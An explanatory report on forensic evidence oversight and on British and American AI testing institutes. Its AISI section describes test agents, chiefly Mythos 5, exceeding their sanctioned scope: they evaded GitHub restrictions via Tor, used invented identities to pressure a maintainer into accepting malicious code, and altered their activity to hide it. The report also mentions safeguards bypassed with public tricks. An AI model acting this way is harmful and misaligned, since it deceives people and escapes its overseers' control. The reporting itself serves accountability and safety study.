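The Lords committee warned in 2019 that the market was "becoming dysfunctional" and wanted the regulator to oversee its stability as well as its quality, but Parliament gave the regulator powers over quality only. In 2025 the Westminster Commission concluded that forensic science was in a "graveyard spiral" that was leading to unsolved crimes and wrongful convictions, according to *Westminster Commission co-chaired by the President publishes its findings on forensic science* (St John's College, Oxford, 2025).

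Jones agreed with much of this when she gave evidence in January 2026. She said that closing the Forensic Science Service and leaving decisions to local forces had not worked, and that she was shocked by how little the Home Office knew about forensics across the country. But she thought the system had become more stable since 2019, and she rejected following Scotland in taking forensics away from the police.

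Later that month the government published plans for a National Police Service, which would make forensics a national responsibility, according to Public Sector Executive. Ministers expect common standards and joint purchasing to save money and reduce a backlog of about 20,000 digital devices. The Home Office's director of forensic services, Amanda-Jane Balfour, said she would not simply move everything into one national body, and Jones still wanted private companies to be involved.

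In February another critical report from the Lords committee warned that police-led analysis risks unconscious bias and that the regulator would find it hard to oversee a near-monopoly, according to Solicitor News' *National scandal looms as forensic science system found in crisis*. If the regulator stopped Eurofins from doing a common test, police forces might have nowhere else to send their samples. A national police service would give the customer more bargaining power with Eurofins, but its own laboratories could become just as difficult to shut down.

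The UK government replied to the committee in April 2026. The barrister James Miller called the response "lacklustre" in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026). In its plan, the government says only that the new service will take on all national policing responsibilities "in time".

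## Fingerprint comparison: a mistaken identification and the measurement of error

Fingerprint examiners worked on criminal cases for about a century before anyone measured on a large scale how often they were wrong. The FBI paid for the research after its laboratory matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack in Spain to an innocent lawyer in Oregon.

### How the FBI matched the wrong man

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes what happened next.

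An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked the main features of one print and used software to search databases that covered more than 47 million people. For each database, the software listed up to 20 of the most similar prints, and the examiner decided whether any of them matched. Green concluded that the fourth print on one list matched. It belonged to Brandon Mayfield, whose fingerprints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager.

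The print had come from an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, who was not in the database, so the search could find only similar prints from other people. Mayfield's was unusually similar. The FBI had identified him using points where ridges end or split, and it later used ten of the same points to help identify Daoud. A larger database is more likely to contain a stranger's print this close.

The similarity does not fully explain the error. Once the examiners had found about ten matching points, they began to see others in the unclear print that existed only in Mayfield's. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which matched Daoud's finger.

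The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield at all. Under FBI rules, one difference without a valid explanation rules out a match, so the examiners explained this one as a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person. But the ridges ran consistently across the gap between the two parts, and the pressure was the same in both, which suggested a single touch.

### Why verification did not catch the error

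A second examiner had to verify every identification. Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and he agreed. Wieners agreed too, although he said the upper left part of the print had given him "heartburn from the get-go".

At least two other examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to complete in the time available. The other did not think the upper left part was a separate touch, but he also ran out of time and may have mentioned his concerns only in passing. Neither was an official verifier, so the official count would have been three in favour and none against.

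Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought that Massey's knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the verification. The Inspector General, however, found no compelling evidence that the verification procedure had biased Massey. One reason was that Massey declined to be interviewed and had not been required to record his reasoning. Another was that a court-appointed expert, who had no FBI colleague to contradict, also matched the print to Mayfield.

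However, the court had asked its expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert presumably knew the FBI's conclusion. The expert's agreement suggests that the error could happen without loyalty to colleagues, but it is weaker evidence that expecting a match played no part. The Inspector General still recommended blind verification, which hides the first examiner's answer from the second. He also wanted examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's, as in the sequential unmasking of DNA evidence.

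### How the FBI handled the Spanish disagreement

On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Green and Wieners looked again and reached the same conclusion as before. Two days later, an FBI counterterrorism official wrote that the laboratory was "absolutely confident" in the match. The laboratory had not yet found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. The Inspector General thought it should have done that first, then given the prints to an examiner who had not already taken a position.

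Instead, Wieners went to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's reasoning. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity but thought that the upper left part of the print ruled out a match. After his presentation they agreed to re-examine the prints. The FBI's representative in Madrid wrote the next day that they "seemed satisfied with the FBI's identification". The representative later told the Inspector General that they had not accepted it and that he had not known what they would decide.

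Meanwhile, FBI agents had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The examiners did not know this when they made the match, but they knew it by the time the Spanish police disagreed. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had lacked these associations. The Inspector General concluded that the information probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, although overconfidence and the similarity of the prints mattered more. Such details therefore need to be kept from examiners during any second comparison as well as the first.

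The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, fearing that press interest would alert him to the investigation. On 19 May, the day the court's expert confirmed the match, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print was Daoud's. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. The error was discovered because a laboratory in another country had examined the same print and kept looking for its source, a check that few suspects can count on.

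### Measuring errors with pairs of known origin

In 2006 an FBI committee recommended "black box" testing of examiners, according to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022). In this kind of test, researchers give examiners pairs of prints, knowing which pairs come from the same finger, and record their answers without asking how they reached them. A false positive is a reported match between prints from different sources, and a false negative is the exclusion of a finger that left the print.

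The first large study was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), by Bradford Ulery and colleagues. In it, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 of the pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. The researchers made the different-finger pairs difficult by taking them from searches of the FBI database, where Mayfield's print had been found.

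Examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons, a rate of 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that rate is about 0.3 per cent if the comparisons were independent. False negatives were much more common, at 7.5 per cent, and 85 per cent of examiners made at least one false negative. No two examiners made the same false positive, so blind verification would probably have caught all six.

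The 0.1 per cent is the share of comparisons between non-matching prints that ended in a false match. The National Institute of Justice misread it as the share of declared matches that were wrong. The two shares can differ greatly. Suppose that a database search returns 20 candidates and includes the right finger one time in five. In 500 searches, examiners would see the right finger 100 times and a wrong one 9,900 times. At the rates in the 2011 study, they would correctly identify about 60 people and wrongly identify about 15, so a fifth of their matches would be wrong. The real share should be lower, because most candidates are easier to rule out than the ones in the study, and verification would catch some mistakes.

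The study also had limits. Most participants were volunteers, and all knew they were being tested. Ulery and colleagues thought disguising the tests as casework might not be feasible for many agencies, although Houston's laboratory later did this on a small scale. The FBI funded the research, and two of the four authors worked in its laboratory.

### Whether examiners repeat their own decisions

About seven months later, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) retested 72 of the examiners. Each received 25 pairs from the first test, without being told they had seen them before. They repeated 89 per cent of their identifications and 90 per cent of their exclusions. Most changed answers became inconclusive, which suggests that examiners differed mainly over how much evidence is enough.

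Agreement was lower on hard comparisons:

| Examiner's rating of the comparison | Same examiner repeated an identification | Another examiner made the same identification |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious, easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% |

Examiners repeated none of the four false positives that the researchers retested, but four is too few to show that such errors never persist. They repeated 30 per cent of their false negatives, while the researchers estimated that a different examiner would have made the same false negative only 19 per cent of the time. A fresh examiner is therefore a better check than a second look by the same person, but still an imperfect one, because many examiners misjudge some pairs of prints.

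### A larger database and one bad examiner

The FBI's database held prints from about 58 million people when researchers chose the false pairs for the 2011 study, and about 128 million by 2021, according to Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022). Noblis, a non-profit research organisation, ran both studies with the FBI. Searching a larger database should produce false candidates that look more like the print being searched, so the researchers wanted to know whether examiners now made more mistakes like the one in Mayfield's case.

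In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), Austin Hicklin and colleagues reported 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that each examiner was assigned 80 pairs of prints from different people and 20 from the same finger, but did not know the proportions. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2 per cent of responses to pairs from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 4.2 per cent of responses to pairs from the same finger. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false matches had become more common.

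The 4.2 per cent includes prints that examiners judged too poor to compare, so it is not directly comparable with the 7.5 per cent in 2011. Without those prints, the newer figure is about 5 per cent.

One participant made most of the false matches. Without that person, the false-match rate would have been less than half as high, and with two such people it might have been much higher. An average from 156 examiners may therefore be a poor guide to any one examiner's error rate. No two examiners made the same false match, but other examiners reproduced 15 per cent of the false exclusions.

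### What to do with inconclusive answers

Researchers almost always score inconclusive answers as correct, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022). This scoring matters a great deal because examiners give so many inconclusive answers.

Of every 1,000 responses to pairs from the same finger in the 2025 study, about 626 were identifications, 42 were false exclusions and 175 were inconclusive. In the rest, the examiner judged the crime-scene print useless. Among the other 843 responses, the error rate is 42/843, or 5 per cent, if inconclusive answers count as correct. If they are left out, it is 42/668, or 6 per cent. If they count as errors, it is 217/843, or 26 per cent.

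The table gives the same calculation for both studies. The 2011 figures come from *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025).

| Study and true answer | Inconclusive counts as correct | Left out | Counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, different sources | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| 2011, same finger | 7.5% | 14% | 55% |
| 2025, different people | 0.2% | 0.3% | 16% |
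| 2025, same finger | 5% | 6% | 26% |

Some researchers, including Itiel Dror, treat inconclusive answers as potential errors, while others say they can be left out. Either rule can give odd results. If inconclusive answers counted as correct, an examiner who always gave them would have a perfect record but be useless to a court. Counting them all as errors would penalize examiners for admitting that a smudge is unreadable.

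Luby and Kadane look instead at the pattern of answers. Imagine eight examiners who each judge the same four pairs, with a quarter of all answers inconclusive. If two examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do, the examiners are the cause. If all eight give that answer on one pair and on no other, the cause is the pair. For the many cases in between, Luby and Kadane measure how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners and how much it varies between pairs:

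share due to examiners = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between pairs)

They treat only this share of the inconclusive answers as potential errors. For many pairs in the 2011 fingerprint study, the examiners all agreed on whether they could reach a conclusion. Examiners disagreed far more in a study of bullets, where some never answered "inconclusive" and others did so more than 90 per cent of the time. Laboratory policy may explain part of this disagreement, and the formula cannot separate the effect of policy from that of poor skill. The FBI, for example, does not let its examiners rule out a gun from fine marks alone unless they have a gun of the same make and model.

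### A valid method and a reliable examiner

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a report on when courts should admit this kind of evidence. The report distinguished a method's foundational validity, meaning that studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, from its validity as applied, meaning that the expert in the case used it reliably.

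For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST wanted several independent black box studies. It also favoured blind tests and researchers with no stake in the result. According to Forensic Resources' *PCAST Report*, fingerprint comparison met the standard, but PCAST called its false positive rate substantial and probably higher than many jurors would expect. To show validity as applied, an expert must, among other things, have undergone appropriate proficiency testing.

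Several courts cited the PCAST report when they limited what firearms examiners could tell juries. In January 2021 the Justice Department published a rebuttal, arguing that examiners compare features by eye and do not measure them, so the standards of measurement science do not apply. The department also said that no single method of validation is correct and no single error rate fits all laboratories, examiners or cases. The Innocence Project (2021) accused the department of rejecting the PCAST report's scientific principles.

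The department's objection about measurement is weak, because researchers can count wrong answers whether or not examiners take measurements. Its objection about study design is stronger. PCAST praised the 2011 study even though the participants knew they were being tested, so a study can be useful without meeting every ideal. More recently, *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* has treated validity as a matter of degree rather than as pass or fail.

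The department was also right that no single error rate fits every examiner, as the 2025 study's worst participant showed, but that makes evidence about the individual examiner more important. In 2004 an appeals court recommended that prosecutors present the error rates of their own expert witnesses. Courts have often relied on the general rate instead. In a case about a bombing at a San Diego courthouse, the judge cited the 2011 study's 0.1 per cent rate when admitting the fingerprint evidence. That rate supported the method but did not measure how well the analyst in the case had applied it.

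The black box studies give little information about any one examiner's false positive rate. Participants in the 2011 study judged an average of 33 pairs from different sources, so even with a perfect record, the upper limit on an examiner's rate was almost 9 per cent. For the 80 such pairs assigned in the 2025 study, the limit would be nearly 4 per cent. A laboratory could learn more by combining an examiner's results over several years, provided the tests were as difficult as comparisons with the closest candidates from a database search.

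## The UK AI Security Institute: testing with developers' consent

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can check a developer's claims about an unreleased model only if the developer hands the model over, and no British law requires developers to do so. In the Mayfield case, by contrast, Spanish examiners could contradict the FBI because they had the fingerprint themselves.

### Access by agreement

AISI began with a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. The companies whose models AISI would test were thus involved from the start. AISI still receives models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI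 agents implicated in new breaches*.

Under these agreements, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested two models in 2024 before their release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They examined each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published their findings after each release. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, which the American testers got past in most cases using publicly known tricks. In both reports, the institutes warned that more time and effort might have changed the findings.

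By 2026 the agreements gave AISI access to models that the public could not use. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release in April because it could find weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. According to the law firm Wiggin, Anthropic let a small number of users, including AISI, test Mythos. AISI found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Two ministers passed this finding on to companies in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), so that the companies could prepare for more capable attackers. The government could not easily have got this warning without Anthropic's consent to the testing.

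AISI also uses its tests to track how fast models are improving. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), reports that AISI published an estimate in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year. The most recent models were well above the trend.

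### A cyber test that went wrong

AISI's *Incident Report* describes in unusual detail how the institute now tests for hacking ability, because one of its tests went badly wrong in July 2026.

AISI tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Staff give an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works towards it alone over many steps. In July, staff ran seven models on an existing range and a new one to compare the two ranges, for 122 runs in all. The agents ran inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but they had open access to the internet, as a human attacker would. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop a model from helping with an attack. AISI can do this because it is a "trusted testing partner" of the developers.

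In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent took most of the out-of-bounds actions in a sustained effort. It also left messages, accounts and files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent.

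In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

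AISI's security staff noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, but AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected the problem only because the agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub.

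Some of the causes were ordinary laboratory faults. In a number of runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so it appeared to the agent to be impossible without going beyond the intended scope. Such errors affect the test's accuracy as well as its safety. A capable model may fail a task that looks impossible, and its score will then understate the danger it poses. AISI promised to check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. It also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

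AISI and the government described the failure differently. AISI called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and noted that deliberate internet access had been common in the field. Narayan told Parliament that comprehensive monitoring and existing best practice, as advised by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), would "almost certainly" have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Narayan was right, AISI had not followed advice that was available from another part of the same government.

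### How AISI investigated itself

AISI published its account in August 2026, after telling GitHub and helping it remove what the agents had left behind. It also contacted other affected parties and began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. It said that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would review the incident, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope.

AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designed evaluations, with help from the NCSC. AISI could then resume most of its testing.

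AISI was much more open than the Washington crime laboratory, whose managers had kept contradictory results from prosecutors. But it decided for itself what to investigate, what to publish and when it was safe to start again. An accredited laboratory would also have had to convince an outside assessor that it had corrected the faults. METR's review could provide some of this scrutiny, although METR cannot suspend AISI's work.

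In October AISI published a second investigation, into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

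AISI had a stake in this question, because the more the model was to blame, the less AISI's test design was. Anthropic had the opposite interest and, according to AISI (2026), did its own analysis. Having both analyses is better than having either alone, but neither organisation was disinterested.

### What developers see first, and what the public never sees

These reports show that AISI will publish unflattering findings about a named developer's model, even when it needs that developer's cooperation. They are weaker evidence that it would do the same after an ordinary evaluation. The attack on real people was hard to keep quiet because GitHub and the project's maintainer already knew about it, whereas only AISI, the developer and perhaps some officials would know about a disappointing result in a routine test.

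AISI's private reports to developers can be more useful than the findings it chooses to publish. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Developers can fix a weakness more safely if attackers do not know about it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the published findings are typical, or whether AISI more often withholds those that would embarrass a developer or a minister.

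It is also unclear how much influence developers have over the published text. In its incident report, AISI said it was working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, but did not say whether either company had seen a draft or could ask for changes. A developer may have good reasons to comment, such as correcting a factual error or removing details that would help an attacker, but it may also want gentler wording. Readers could tell which kind of change a developer wanted if AISI stated in each report who saw the draft and what changes they requested, leaving out any dangerous details. AISI would still be disclosing much less than Houston's crime laboratory publishes about its internal workings.

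### Seventeen days without assured access

In September 2026, AISI's access to American models became uncertain. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In Parliament, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report.

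The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

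The White House reversed its position in October. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted.

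AISI's first tier of tests was designed to take only one to two weeks, so a seventeen-day delay could mean that AISI did no testing before release if the developer kept to its launch date. AISI would then be studying a model that the public already had, when its advice on safeguards would be much less useful.

The episode also showed that AISI depends on others in a way that crime laboratories rarely do. It needs the developer's consent, and the developer may need the goodwill of its own government. Nothing in the White House's stated reasons suggests that the British government or AISI had done anything to lose Anthropic's or OpenAI's trust. A third party had asked the companies to wait, and they had no legal duty to Britain that would have given them a reason to refuse.

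### AISI's place in government

It is hard to tell which department AISI belongs to. The government reorganised its science and business departments in 2026, and by September Narayan was a minister in both the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of the old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Even so, AISI works close to the centre of power. The Cabinet Office issued Narayan's statement about AISI's incident and announced the appointment of the institute's vice-chair.

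That vice-chair is Jade Leung, who had been AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), alongside her new role at AISI she would be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

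Having one person do both government jobs helps ministers understand AISI's test results, and AISI's work is of little use if nobody in power understands it. But the arrangement also connects the evaluator to its customer at a senior level. In the announcement, Narayan thanked Leung for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, which the government created to attract data centres. Someone responsible for both would have reason to worry about how a harsh finding might affect investment. Nothing suggests that Leung softened a finding, but under ISO/IEC 17025 the combination would count as a risk to impartiality.

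AISI is also connected to the developers through its staff. It recruited Leung from OpenAI and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. It could hardly avoid such hiring, because few people outside the companies have worked with the most advanced models. But evaluators risk having to judge the work of former colleagues or possible future employers. A rule that bars staff from testing a company they recently left would address the first risk but not the second, since nobody knows in advance who will leave for which company.

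The best-documented moves from government to AI developers are by politicians and advisers, not AISI's testers. Sunak, who founded the institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official committee that vets such jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector while in office. In 2026 Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who also chairs ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told Narayan that this created "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA is separate from AISI, so the case provides little evidence about AISI's own work, but it does show that the government and the developers recruit from the same small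 group of people.

The government funds AISI and gave its predecessor £100 million in 2023. In September 2026, Narayan announced a further £115 million for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents, but did not say whether AISI would receive any of it. Public money protects the institute from financial pressure by developers, but because it sits inside a department, ministers can change its budget or remit without passing a law.

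Parliament is supposed to provide some oversight of AISI, but the institute has been slow to respond to it. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting requested in July 2026. AISI was dealing with its security incident for part of that time. Even so, it particularly needs to answer questions from elected representatives because it asks the public to trust tests it will not fully publish.

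### The case for legal powers

The same committee, by then with a wider remit and a longer name, published its conclusions on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but found ten gaps in the way Britain manages the risks of AI. Several concern AISI directly:

- AISI has no statutory power to obtain models.
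- Nobody independently verifies developers' claims about safety.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release, or to report serious incidents.
- No public body can restrict or stop the release of a model.

The committee also wanted controls on how developers use models internally before release. AISI's own incident supports this, because the agents caused damage during a test of configurations that the public could not buy, and a law that applied only at release would not have covered that test.

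The committee argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access, disclosure or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Suppose AISI concludes that a model's safeguards are too weak, and the developer disagrees. If AISI publishes its finding, the developer may give it less help next time, but if AISI stays silent, the public hears only the company's account. A power to demand access would remove the threat of losing that help, though the developer could still ignore AISI's advice unless another body could stop the release.

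Legal powers would also have limits. As the committee acknowledged, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release it there late or not at all. People could still download models that a foreign company had made freely available. And if the US government forbade American companies to share a model that British law required them to submit for testing, they could not obey both governments.

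Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, which gives ministers until January 2027. Their earlier statements are consistent with either answer. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models, as oliritchie reminded the government in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. On 4 September 2026 Onwurah asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough. Narayan spoke of strengthening cyber-security guidance and codes in his statement three days later, but announced no power for AISI to demand models.

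### What consent makes possible

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, consider AISI highly effective without such powers. They credit it with attracting technical staff to government at salaries below industry levels, and with building Inspect, free evaluation software that other countries' institutes and independent testers also use. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The committee attributed AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wanted to protect both.

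AISI itself is wary of becoming an enforcer. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after reports of the White House's change of mind, that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers but wanted to work with them on good practice that might later become formal technical standards.

The best evidence for testing with consent is the access AISI gets. Anthropic gave it Mythos while keeping the model from most customers, and developers let it turn off filters that protect everyone else. A law could order a company to hand over a model, and perhaps to remove its filters, but it would be harder to order engineers to explain which prompts work best or to mention a weakness AISI had not thought to ask about. A company that expected a fine might let its lawyers answer every question. Voluntary testing can also start as soon as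 both sides agree, whereas a legal demand may be appealed.

But this evidence comes mostly from periods when AISI, the developers and Washington all wanted the tests to happen. A developer gets a free security check by experts and can tell customers that a government institute has examined its model. It has less reason to cooperate when it expects a bad result or fears falling behind a competitor. Companies that never cooperate also escape scrutiny before release, however risky their models are.

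A legal power of access need not replace cooperation. Parliament could give the government this power and expect AISI to use it only when a developer refused access. Most developers might then continue to cooperate voluntarily, partly to avoid a formal demand. But they might still become more guarded, and nobody can measure in advance how much information AISI would lose.

### Should the evaluator also be the regulator?

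The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator. In its view, the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, and research should inform those decisions. This suggests that one body should test models and another should decide what developers must do about the results.

There are several arguments for keeping evaluation and enforcement apart. Developers may tell an evaluator things that they would hide from an enforcer. An institute that had publicly approved a safeguard might be slow to admit that the safeguard had failed. AISI is also helping developers to write good practice, so if it enforced the rules it would be judging its own advice. UKAS does not allow its own assessors to have this conflict.

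The main difficulty is deciding which test results AISI should share with the regulator. If AISI had to pass on every serious finding, developers would have little reason to treat the two bodies differently and would guard their secrets from both. But the regulator might not learn about the most dangerous models if AISI could keep its findings to itself. As a compromise, AISI could be required to report only findings above a published threshold of danger, while it and the developer fixed smaller weaknesses in private. Someone would still have to decide when a finding crossed the threshold, and developers would pressure AISI to decide that it had not.

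A separate regulator would also need its own expert testers to tell when AISI was wrong. Without them, it would depend on AISI much as AISI depends on developers. It would have to hire them from the small pool of people that AISI and the developers already compete for.

### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the government in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI might improve faster than people could control it. They said they believed this could happen on the current course, but remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Developers increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human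 involvement had come much closer in recent months. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published it. He used it to argue for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, with principles including transparency and independent verification of AI development. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, presents human control of AI as the core principle. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he appeared at the committee.

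The letter shows that dependence on developers has not stopped AISI's directors from saying that the companies' safety methods may prove inadequate. It is weaker evidence of independence from ministers, because the warning supported a policy the prime minister wanted to promote. A harder test would be a letter that contradicted him, such as one saying that a model from a company planning to invest in Britain was too dangerous to release. AISI has no statutory right to publish such a letter if ministers object.

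## The US centre CAISSI: independence from developers and from the White House

In 2026 the White House was able to interrupt the British institute's access to American models. The White House has much more control over the American institute, CAISSI, which is part of the president's administration. CAISSI lost two directors between April and July 2026. According to unnamed officials, it was told in June to stop publishing reports on the models it tested.

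### From safety institute to super intelligence centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He prefers "super intelligence", and within two weeks news agencies were calling the centre CAISSI.

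The centre's purpose had changed along with its name. In March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for it, including the spread of AI through the US economy, support for the adoption of American AI abroad, and competition with China (NIST, 2026). An evaluator with these aims has some reason to want American models to do well. Under ISO/IEC 17025, that would count as a risk to impartiality, as it would for a crime laboratory whose parent agency wanted convictions.

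Developers give the centre access by agreement. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST test major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Later that month the department removed the section of its website that described them, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

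Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer put the centre's total for 2026 at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to be spent over two years. The British institute, AISI, has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. This may help explain why the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. However, the American centre may have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not mention.

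### Two directors in three months

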